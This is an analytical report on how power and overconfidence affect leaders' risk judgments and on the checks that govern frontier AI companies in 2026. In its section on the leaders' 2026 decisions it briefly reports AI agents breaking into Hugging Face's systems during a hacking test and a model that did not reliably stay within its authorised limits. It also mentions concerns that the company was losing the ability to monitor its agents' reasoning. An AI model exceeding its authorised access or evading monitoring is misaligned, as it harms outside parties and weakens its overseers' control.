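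Overconfident chief executives and those whose confidence was justified both made more takeovers than other chief executives did. In a 2011 version of the paper, *Can strong boards and trading experience help CEOs make better decisions?*, Kolasinski and Li defined a strong board as one with four to 12 directors, most of them independent. Strong boards reduced takeovers by the overconfident group but not by the other. If this is right, independent directors can tell the two groups apart, which makes them more useful than a rule that restrains everyone equally.

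This measure can mislabel chief executives as overconfident, because bad luck can make a sensible share purchase lose money. A poor takeover may also lower the share price over the next two years and so cause the loss that identifies the chief executive as overconfident. Companies also do not acquire strong boards at random. Kolasinski and Li reply that a hidden difference between companies could explain their result only if it weakened the link between overconfidence and takeovers, rather than just making takeovers rarer. Adjusting for other company characteristics did not change their result. But a domineering chief executive might both push through bad deals and keep independent people off the board, so some of the apparent benefit of strong boards might come from not having such a chief executive.

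These studies measured chief executives' confidence mainly through their dealings in shares and options, and the average changed little over the years Banerjee and his co-authors studied. The reforms probably limited what overconfident people could do more than they changed what those people believed. In *Watching the Wolves*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues report that the reforms also changed how companies with powerful chief executives and previously weak governance used their resources. A board's veto protects people from a bad decision as well as a change in the chief executive's mind would, but only while the board remains independent.

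Independent directors also mainly protect shareholders. A perfectly independent board that cared only about the company's returns would approve the hypothetical research project that earned shareholders $16 million on average while costing society $14 million.

Overconfident chief executives do sometimes seem to learn. Kolasinski and Li found that their takeovers improved after they had lost their own money on the company's shares. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, found that overconfident chief executives appeared to behave more cautiously after shareholders sued the company. Learning from a loss or lawsuit may be acceptable if it leads to better takeovers, but a leader who becomes careful only after causing a disaster does so too late to help its victims.

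### Training leaders and their crews

Calibration training has people practice matching their confidence to their accuracy, or shows them how overconfident most people are. In Friedman's study of national security officials, a short training session improved their judgments. This is encouraging because such a session is easy to provide and the participants were working officials, though many of them only advised decision-makers. An improvement on test questions does not show that an official will still express more doubt a year later, when her own policy is at stake.

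Someone else can also correct a leader's estimates without changing her mind. If stock market returns follow a bell curve and the finance executives' ranges had the right midpoint, an analyst could have raised the share of returns that fell inside their ranges from 36% to the intended 80% by making the ranges about 2.7 times as wide. But this correction requires a long record of forecasts and results, which nobody has for disasters that happen once in several decades. Better calibration also wouldn't help a leader who correctly puts the risk at 7% but counts only half of the harm.

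In several well-known airline crashes, junior officers noticed a problem but did not press the captain hard enough to stop him. Airlines have tried to correct this with crew resource management, training that teaches junior officers to state a concern plainly and repeat it if necessary. It also teaches captains to ask for objections and take them seriously.

Evaluations have generally found better attitudes and teamwork after the training, but it is hard to prove that the training prevents crashes, because crashes are rare and aircraft and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Still, it is one of the few remedies that people with real authority practise regularly, because regulators require it even of those who feel they don't need it.

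A company could train its engineers in the same way, but partial success might not be enough. If training led the frightened engineers in the earlier example to report 60% of the faults they noticed instead of a quarter, the chance of a fault when the leader heard nothing would fall from 8% to about 5.5%, still above the 5% threshold for going ahead. An executive whose product endangers other people may also have less to lose from ignoring a warning than a captain, who is on the plane himself.

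### Imagining failure and assigning a critic

In a "premortem", a team supposes that its plan has failed and each member writes down why. Because criticism is part of the task, people can raise doubts without seeming disloyal. A premortem should also help with overprecision. The leader who put the chance of failure at 2% would have raised it to 5.6% if she had allowed a one-in-five chance that her analysis had missed something. Seeing a list of plausible causes that her analysis left out might have persuaded her to do so.

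Researchers have mostly measured how many causes of failure people list, or how confident they feel afterwards, rather than whether their decisions improve. If a leader tends to overestimate her control, a long list could even leave her more confident than before, because she may believe she could prevent every failure on it.

Another method is to assign someone to argue against the plan. In experiments, assigned critics have sometimes helped groups make better decisions, but people who really disagree tend to provoke more original thinking. A leader knows that an assigned critic may not believe his own argument, and a critic who depends on her for promotion may choose weak objections. In the experiments by Tost, Gino and Larrick, powerful participants ignored experts much more often when they expected to compete with those experts, which suggests that a leader may also dismiss a critic she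 sees as an opponent.

A leader can get more honest disagreement by withholding her opinion at first. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, Tetlock argued in 1985 that having to answer to others can be oppressive, as in groupthink, but can encourage complex thinking when people know in advance that they must explain their views to an unknown audience. Five managers who privately put the chance of failure at 8% have less reason to adjust their answers to suit the leader if they don't know she favours 3%. This only works if she can hide her preference, which is difficult if she has promoted the project in public for months.

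### Term limits and the adviser who says no

Jarrett reports that Owen and Davidson saw the best hope of preventing hubris in political arrangements such as the two-term limit on American presidents. They also wanted a climate in which leaders are accountable. A term limit should help if power gradually makes people overconfident, because it removes them before the change goes too far. It can also help if a leader's judgment stays the same but her control over colleagues grows, because her successor starts with less control.

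Owen and Davidson's cases give little support to term limits. George W. Bush served under a two-term limit, but the September 11 attacks, which Owen blames for his hubris, came only eight months after he took office. Owen blames Blair's hubris on the Kosovo war, which began about two years after he became prime minister. An eight-year limit would have removed Blair in 2005, two years after the invasion of Iraq. The same limit would have shortened Thatcher's time in office by about three and a half years, but nobody can say whether a successor would have judged risks better.

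Term limits also weaken accountability to voters. A president in her final term can't run again, so she may care less about a disaster that becomes visible after she leaves. Term limits force out good leaders along with bad ones, too. To measure the overall effect, researchers would need to compare the quality of decisions made by similar leaders with and without a limit, not just how long they served.

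Owen also proposes that leaders have a trusted person to restrain them. He told The Conversation that Franklin Roosevelt's adviser Louis Howe coined the word "toe-holder" for someone in this role. Owen says he believes he has hubris in his own character, and that his wife and an assistant of 30 years act as his toe-holders by telling him when he behaves badly.

The idea is plausible because a toe-holder supplies the criticism that flatterers and frightened subordinates withhold. But Owen supports it only with examples. People are likely to remember a frank adviser whose leader blundered after losing him, as Roosevelt did after Howe's death, and to forget advisers whose objections had no effect. Leaders who keep a critic close for decades may also have been more open to criticism from the start, in which case the adviser's presence would be a sign of good judgment rather than its cause.

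### How the remedies compare

Several of these remedies work only if the leader is willing to use them. She can cancel a premortem or dismiss an adviser, and she is most likely to do so when she feels most sure of herself. A board can veto her decisions without her consent if someone else appoints the directors, but the veto may not persuade her that she was wrong.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Quality of the evidence | Tested on people with real power? | Can the leader switch it off? |
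|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining one's methods to an audience of unknown views | One-sided reasoning; discounting other people's losses | Fairly good in laboratories, mixed among professionals | Rarely; mostly students, with some lawyers and advertising staff | Yes, unless someone else chooses the audience and the timing |
| Instructions to consider others' perspectives | Overlooking what others know or feel | Weak for risk, which the experiments did not measure | Executive MBA students, in exercises | Yes |
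| Independent board | Acting on overconfidence | Fairly good, but without random assignment | Yes, chief executives | Not alone, unless she controls the votes or the choice of directors |
| Calibration training | Excessive certainty | Promising on test questions, unproven for major decisions | Working officials, many with little power | Yes |
| Crew training | Silent subordinates; captains who don't listen | Fair for teamwork, uncertain for crashes | Yes, airline captains | No, where regulators require it |
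| Imagining failure in advance | Missing causes of failure; excessive certainty | Weak | Little | Yes |
| Assigned dissent | Too much agreement around the leader | Mixed | Little | Yes |
| Term limits | Harm from long tenure; growing control over colleagues | Examples only | Used on presidents, but not in a controlled test | With difficulty, though some rulers have abolished them |
| Restraining adviser | Flattery; contempt for advice | Examples only | Not in a controlled test | Yes, by dismissing or ignoring the adviser |

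## Are the people who steer frontier AI exposed to these effects?

The people who steer frontier AI work under many of the conditions that the research links to bold or badly informed decisions. But no published study appears to have measured whether power has affected their judgment. The public record shows how much control they have and what they have done with it, but not how they privately judged the odds. Several explanations unrelated to power also fit their conduct in 2026.

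### Has anyone measured the effects in AI leaders?

The closest study to this question is *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025), a short preliminary report based on questionnaires about the personal power of people who work in the field. One respondent, identified as Lindsay, has directed an academic research institute for more than ten years and fears that humanity is racing ahead without knowing how to control AI smarter than people. Lindsay's case shows that someone can hold a senior post for a decade and still worry about the danger. But academic directors do not decide when to release frontier models, and someone who worries about a risk may still misjudge its size.

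Other writers have offered opinions about AI leaders without measuring anything. *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (2023), a commentary from the Swiss business school IMD, appeared after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. It argues that overconfidence and narcissism may lead technology executives to take bold risks for growth, and that these traits are dangerous when the product is AI. Researchers could use the algorithm that Akstinaite and colleagues trained on hubristic speech to analyze interviews with AI executives, but the doubts about that method would apply here too.

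To test this directly, leaders would need to write down how likely they think each risk is before each decision, so that their estimates could be compared with what happened. Companies could collect these estimates for fairly common events, such as a new model breaking out of its test environment within three months. However many they collected, the estimates would not show whether a leader is right about a catastrophe that has never occurred.

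### Who holds the votes?

Discretion is the easiest condition to check, because companies that sell shares to the public must disclose who controls the votes.

| Company | Who holds the most votes | Share of votes | Does the chief executive control them alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Elon Musk | About 85% before its listing | Yes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% in 2025 | Yes |
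| Alphabet, owner of Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | A little over half in 2025 | No, neither of them is chief executive |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders together | 50.1% through one joint share, and 1.6% each through their own | No, he has one vote in seven on the joint share |
| OpenAI | Not listed; a non-profit foundation appoints the directors | Not applicable | No |

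Musk has the most control. He merged his AI company xAI into the rocket maker SpaceX in 2026, and SpaceX listed its shares in June. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public, lists ordinary shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. Class B holders also elect most of the board. Musk holds about 94% of the Class B shares, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. SpaceX sold only about 4% of the company in June, all in one-vote shares, so the listing barely reduced his majority of the votes.

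Musk is also SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and only the Class B shareholders can remove him from these posts. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk said that such a provision is uncommon, because companies usually leave the removal of a chief executive to the board (Wang and Binnie, 2026, *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*).

Shares that carry ten votes each can let one person control a company while bearing only a small part of its losses. If one person owns all of these shares and nobody else has more than one vote per share, that person needs only a little over 9% of the company to outvote everyone else. They would decide everything that goes to a shareholder vote but bear only about 9% of any fall in the company's value. Musk's stake in SpaceX is much larger than 9%, so he has far more of his own money at risk than he would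 with the minimum stake.

Zuckerberg's control of Meta grew as other early holders of Facebook shares with extra votes sold them, without any new decision to give him more power. At Alphabet, Page and Brin hold the controlling votes, but Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, run the AI work. Both could lose their jobs if Page and Brin wanted them gone.

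Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. A company owned by its seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. That share carries no right to profits, and its votes follow the public's if most of the founders cannot agree (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each founder's own shares add another 1.6% (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*), so the seven together have about 61%. But an independent trust elects four of the seven directors.

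Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has much less personal control than Musk. Any four of the seven founders can decide how their joint share is voted, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If each of the other six were equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest, Amodei's vote would decide the outcome only when they split three to three, about 31% of the time.

But these founders are not independent. Two are brother and sister, and all seven left OpenAI together in 2020. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* describes them as close-knit and still united. These ties affect how well they can correct each other. If seven people's errors are unrelated, averaging their estimates cuts the typical error by 62% compared with one person's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, because they share the same friends, information and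 assumptions, averaging cuts it by only 9%.

Altman has no controlling vote at OpenAI, and the directors who dismissed him in November 2023 had no financial stake in it. His return within days suggests that he had a good deal of power anyway, through investors and staff who wanted him back. Experiments on insecure power have conflicting results, so it is unclear how being in his position would affect a leader's judgment of risk.

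Founder control is common in technology. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may improve returns, or founders may be able to demand it only when investors are very eager to buy. Neither figure measures harm to people outside the company.

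Musk has given a reason to limit a founder's control. In July 2025 he told investors in Tesla, his car company, that he wanted enough control to set its direction, but that shareholders should still be able to remove him "if I go crazy". Every Tesla share has one vote, and he was asking for more votes at the time. Shareholders later approved a pay package that could give him those votes. At SpaceX, nobody can remove him without his consent.

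### Tenure, success and praise

Zuckerberg has run Meta since 2004 and Musk has run SpaceX since 2002, though he founded xAI only in 2023. Hassabis has led DeepMind since 2010. Altman became chief executive of OpenAI in 2019, and Amodei has led Anthropic since it was founded in 2021. Most of them have held power longer than the two terms an American president may serve. But the evidence that tenure itself harms judgment is thin and consists largely of retrospective cases.

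The people who steer frontier AI have had major successes recently. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). Its listing raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX initially raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Billett and Qian found that chief executives went on to make worse deals after such successes. But the leaders have had setbacks too. Altman lost his job for several days, and SpaceX lost $4.94 billion in 2025, largely because of its spending on AI.

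Commercial success is weak evidence of safety, and even a good safety record is easy to overrate. Suppose a leader thinks it equally likely that each release has a 2% chance of disaster or a 10% chance. Her overall estimate is 6%, above the 5% threshold in the earlier example. After ten releases without a disaster, she should put about 70% on the lower figure, which brings her estimate down to 4.4%, and she would go ahead. This reasoning is sound if the releases are alike. But if each new model can do things its predecessors couldn't, the first ten releases are poor evidence about the eleventh, and a leader who relies on them will be too confident even if her arithmetic is correct.

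Some of the praise comes from the companies themselves. SpaceX told investors that Musk was "a driving force behind our growth, innovation, and operational success". Anthropic described its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and claimed to have "a low-ego, truth-seeking environment". A company selling shares has an obvious reason to praise its leaders, so these passages don't show what the leaders think of themselves. But people whose careers depend on the leaders were willing to put this praise in a legal document.

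AI leaders also hear far more criticism than most executives. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. But public criticism may not offset private flattery, especially if a leader regards the critics as ignorant or hostile. Park, Westphal and Stern measured what colleagues told chief executives in private, but no comparable record exists for the AI companies.

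### Dependent colleagues, and harms that fall on others

Employees of AI companies depend on their leaders for more than a salary, because much of their pay is in shares. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days after Anthropic's listing to sell, although staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. An engineer who finds what may be a serious fault during those months has a financial reason to hope it isn't, whether or not anyone would punish her for reporting it.

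However, good AI researchers can easily find work elsewhere, which limits their leaders' power over them. Seven people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, for example. Researchers who can leave may speak more freely than the frightened engineers in the earlier example. But they may also leave instead of arguing, and the leader then ends up with colleagues who agree with him.

The evidence is clearest for harms that fall on others. Anthropic warned investors of a "catastrophic AI-related incident" with damages too large for it to insure against, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. If an incident caused $10 trillion of damage and wiped out a company worth $2 trillion, its owners would bear at most a fifth of the loss. In the release example, counting only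 half of the loss was enough to make a bad decision look good.

The founders' own financial exposure is smaller still. At the listing price of $83, each founder's remaining shares and options cover stock worth about $20 billion, but each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge makes greed a weaker explanation for their conduct. It also widens the gap between what they control and what they would lose, because the joint share lets them keep their votes after giving the money away.

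This reasoning doesn't apply to the worst outcomes. A leader whose product killed everyone would die too, along with his family, though he may still care too little about eight billion strangers. In Pitesa and Thau's experiment, students risked their teammates' money while their own was safe. Their position was much more like that of a leader risking an economic or cyber disaster than one risking extinction.

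Meta's case shows how voting control can keep outsiders' complaints from changing a company's policy. The Straits Times reports that Meta for years resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and that in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Mark Zuckerberg held most of the votes, so he could defeat any such proposal. The settlement, about 1% of Meta's market value, doesn't establish that he misjudged the risk. His position may have been reasonable given what was known at the time, and we remember the complaint partly because it proved expensive.

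The psychological effects in the experiments depended largely on feeling powerful, and the people who steer frontier AI may not feel powerful. A person can control a company completely and still feel unable to change where the industry is going. Several AI leaders describe themselves as caught in a race that none of them can stop. If they mean it, they may be overconfident about their own products and quite pessimistic about everything else.

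### Presidents and party leaders

In September 2026 Donald Trump rejected calls for guardrails on AI, saying the only one required was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (*Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, Axios, 2026). Taken literally, this makes one person's judgment the safeguard against errors of judgment, including that person's own. It also assumes that a president would learn of a danger in time and be able to stop it. Experiments on illusory control examine this kind of belief.

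The remark is weak evidence about how he judges risk. Politicians exaggerate, and he was arguing against regulation that he also opposes on economic grounds. He gave no estimate that anyone could check. A president could have written the same sentence whether he thought the danger was small or thought it was large but manageable.

In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo (2026) reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. Creating the office suggests that he thinks the subject needs more than his personal attention. But he can dismiss its head at any time, so Clayton is among the subordinates with the most reason to soften bad news. Trump also faces courts, Congress and a two-term limit that will end his tenure in January 2029 regardless of how his judgment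 changes.

Much less is known about China. Xi Jinping has led the Communist Party since 2012, and in 2018 the legislature removed the presidency's two-term limit. Since 2023 the state has required security assessments for many generative AI services before the public can use them, so a Chinese AI executive has less discretion than an American one. The leadership does not publish its deliberations, so outsiders cannot see what advisers tell Xi about AI or how he responds. His long tenure and the weak formal limits on his power are not enough to show how he judges risk.

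### What the leaders did in 2026

Several of OpenAI's decisions suggest that its leaders take the danger seriously. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*; OpenAI, 2026, *Path to Astra*). In September it paused training again after further incidents. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

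Shelving the model is the best evidence of caution, because OpenAI gave up revenue over a fault it had found before the public could use the model. The pauses are more ambiguous because they came after failures, some of which had already harmed or alarmed outsiders, and a reckless company under public pressure might also have paused. The pauses do show that OpenAI's leaders changed their plans in response to bad news, which is the part of risk judgment that powerful people in the advice experiments did poorly.

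OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026 is harder to interpret. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", and *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026) linked the decision to safety. But in June, before the Hugging Face incident, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had reported that Altman was considering the same delay in the hope of a higher valuation. If that report was right, safety was at most part of the reason.

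Amodei has been unusually open about the problem of power. In February 2026 he said that he was uncomfortable with a few company leaders making decisions of this size. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that even an extra year or two spent making AI systems safe could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Altman and Musk both backed the call. In some experiments, people who saw power as a responsibility took fewer risks and understood others better. These statements fit that view of power, but they required little sacrifice, especially from leaders who expected their rivals to keep going.

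Other decisions suggest a greater willingness to take risks. In the same month as Amodei's remark about a few leaders, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer, 2026) explains that under the new policy Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The original pledge was meant for a time when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it as that time approached.

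In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's registration document, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, its business plan depends on AI that helps build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Three weeks later, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise makes no exception for competitors, so Anthropic would show that it is meaningful by holding back a model while a rival releases one.

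Some leaders keep building a technology they consider extremely dangerous. Amodei told an Axios conference in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A person who believes this and continues may be discounting other people's losses, or he may think the danger would be greater without him. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 25% if his company withdraws and 22% if it stays and develops better safeguards. Staying is then the right decision even for someone who cares about everyone equally. But if its presence makes rivals hurry and raises the chance to 27%, it should withdraw.

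A leader's justification for building frontier AI depends on how much better he is than the people who would take his place, a difference of a few percentage points that nobody can measure. The error to worry about here is therefore overplacement, the tendency to overrate oneself relative to others. The leaders of five companies can't all be safer than the average of the five. A leader could be well informed about AI and honest about the danger, and still be badly wrong about the one estimate that justifies his work.

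### Competition, investors, conviction or selection?

If competition explains the risks leaders take, they should slow down when their rivals do, and anyone else in the same post should behave in much the same way. Anthropic's policy fits this well, since it makes a pause depend on the company's lead, and so does Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down together. But competition doesn't explain why OpenAI shelved a model while its rivals continued, unless its leaders feared that another incident would hurt them more than the delay. A leader who overestimates his own importance would also describe the race in the same terms, because he would think it vital that he win it rather than someone else.

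If companies follow their investors' interests, they should be cautious about disasters that would mainly hurt shareholders and take more risk with those that would mainly hurt other people. Anthropic is under heavy financial pressure. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within a year. That is slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. The company also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, which would let it survive a pause of some months but might not be enough for a long one.

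But investors have little formal control over the founders. Anthropic told its investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. The founders' votes remove one check on their judgment, but also protect them from shareholders who might want a dangerous product released early. More power could therefore make a cautious leader safer and a reckless one more dangerous, which fits the theory that power frees people to act on their existing goals.

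Companies also have stakes in each other. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing over three years, or $45 billion in all. Musk's company would therefore lose a large customer if Anthropic stopped growing for long. His support for slowing down ran against that interest, though he lost nothing by it at the time. It also contrasts with the capital spending of SpaceX's AI business, which rose from $5.6 billion in 2024 to $12.7 billion in 2025, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*.

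If leaders sincerely disagree about the risk from AI, their views should be older than their power and should match what they do. Some of their views are older. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and then helped to found OpenAI. He was therefore willing to build something he considered dangerous before he had a powerful company to run. Zuckerberg had already run Facebook for 12 years when he was asked in 2016 whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, so his answer, "more hysterical", can't show what he would have thought without power. Experts with no stake in these companies disagree about the odds as widely as the leaders do.

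We would expect selection to produce that willingness. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that whoever is willing to build the most powerful systems fastest probably also underestimates the risk the most. This can happen even if nobody is biased. Suppose five developers estimate a danger that is really 7%. Their estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Each developer then has about a 25% chance of estimating the danger at below the 5% threshold and going ahead. The chance that at least one does so is about 77%, and the lowest of the five estimates will average 3.5%.

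In a race, the most optimistic developer sets the pace. Replacing that person with someone humbler would help little if the next most optimistic developer then took the lead. This argument is plausible, but it too is untested, because nobody has collected risk estimates from both the leaders who entered the field and those who stayed out.

If power itself were the main cause, the leaders with the most control would take the greatest risks, and each would take more risks as his control grew. OpenAI, whose chief executive has no controlling vote, made the clearest sacrifices in 2026. This fits the prediction, but OpenAI also had the incidents that made those sacrifices necessary. Anthropic weakened its pledge as its founders grew richer and more influential, which also fits, but its competitors were growing stronger at the same time. With only five companies that differ in many ways, almost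 any pattern could be a coincidence.

Musk offers a slightly better comparison because he runs both SpaceX and Tesla, which both work on AI, and has much less control over Tesla. His character is the same at both companies, so selection can't explain a difference between them. If he accepted dangers at SpaceX that he avoided at Tesla, his greater control at SpaceX would be one possible reason. But Tesla builds cars and robots that can injure its own customers, while SpaceX's xAI builds general-purpose models, and the two companies face different regulators and rivals. To use the comparison, researchers would need to find decisions he made about similar risks at both companies, and the warnings he received beforehand.

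## Can the existing checks on AI leaders correct their judgment?

The existing checks can delay or expose an AI leader's decision, but they can't be relied on to correct the leader's judgment of a risk. At OpenAI, a committee can halt a release, but it hears about the dangers mainly from the executives it oversees. Outside evaluators, who had begun work at both OpenAI and Anthropic by December 2026, may see more than the committee does, but they can't stop a release.

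Four questions can be used to test any check on a leader. Do the people who run it see the relevant information before the decision, or might they learn of a danger only after the release? Are they independent of the leader, or do they owe their positions to him? Can they stop the decision, or only object to it? Would they hold firm if he fought back, or give way? If a check had an 80% chance of passing each test, and the chances were independent, it would pass all four only about 41% of the time.

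### Boards that dismissed a leader and took him back

Dismissing the chief executive is the strongest power most boards have. OpenAI's board used it on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors removed Sam Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

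Three of those four had no job at OpenAI, so they were fairly independent of Altman, and nobody doubted that the four had the legal power to dismiss him. But they could not withstand the reaction to his removal. Employees were about to sell some of their shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and his removal put the sale in doubt.

Later accounts disagree about whether safety played a part. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and his conduct did not require his removal. The summary also criticised the old board for dismissing him without a full inquiry or a chance to respond.

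Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, based largely on material from another executive. He also said the board had been inexperienced and had rushed the process.

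These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A board that doesn't trust what its chief executive tells it can't judge whether the company's products are safe, even if no particular product worries it. If Toner is right about ChatGPT, the directors also had no chance to correct the decision to release it, because they didn't know about it.

Nvidia, which supplies many of the chips AI companies use, went through a similar reversal in November 2026, although it did not concern a decision about AI risk. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after press reports that a foreign intelligence service might have targeted him. On 17 November the chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate him, according to Eastern Eye. Employees, investors and customers pressed for his return, and President Trump publicly joined them on 22 November (Orton, 2026,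 *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The board unanimously reinstated Huang the next day.

Huang's return may show that a board cannot hold a leader to account if investors and staff think the company needs him. Or the directors may have changed their decision because they had learned something new. Nvidia said that meetings with Huang had satisfied the board about his candour, and that senior US officials had given it confidence that his return posed no risk to national security. We would want a board to change its decision for reasons like these.

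The timing makes the second reading harder to accept fully. A committee of independent directors was still investigating when the board reinstated Huang, and the interim chief executive could have stayed until it finished. The officials who reassured the board also worked for a president who had publicly asked for Huang's return. But a long vacancy would have caused problems, and the board may have thought the rest of the investigation was unlikely to change its mind. The board came under pressure and received the new information in the same six days, so outsiders cannot separate their effects.

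The Nvidia board also strengthened its oversight. It had recently formed a committee of independent directors on national security and export controls, and it began looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to a board committee. These measures may be more useful than the power to dismiss Huang, which the board would now find hard to use again.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

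A board that objects to one release needs a way to stop it without removing the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has had the power to delay a release since 2024. When the company restructured in October 2025, the committee became a committee of the non-profit foundation that appoints the company's directors. It can require safety measures, including halting a release. Altman sat on the committee until September 2024. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.

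The foundation is less separate from the company than it sounds, which weakens a check that is strong on paper. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so most of them would be overruling a board they belonged to. It is unclear from public reports whether the committee has ever halted a release or had any part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

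The committee also depends on company leaders to brief it about safety tests, so it needs employees who will tell it what the briefings leave out. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but didn't say which communication was at fault. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

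OpenAI denies this. It said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. The researchers addressed an open letter to the directors and the safety committee, among others, but they had already lost their jobs and could no longer follow the evidence from inside the company.

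Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking either way. Even if OpenAI's account is correct and employees who follow the rules have nothing to fear, someone who isn't sure what the rules allow may decide that talking to an outside evaluator isn't worth the risk.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main check is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and can remove a majority of the board. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company, and the trustees elect their own successors. This makes the trust more independent of Dario Amodei than a board he had chosen himself would be.

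But the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected or replace them. They would also need to understand the danger. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and the trust added the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs in October, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Capable people from other fields can still ask good questions, but they have to trust someone else's account of much of the technical evidence.

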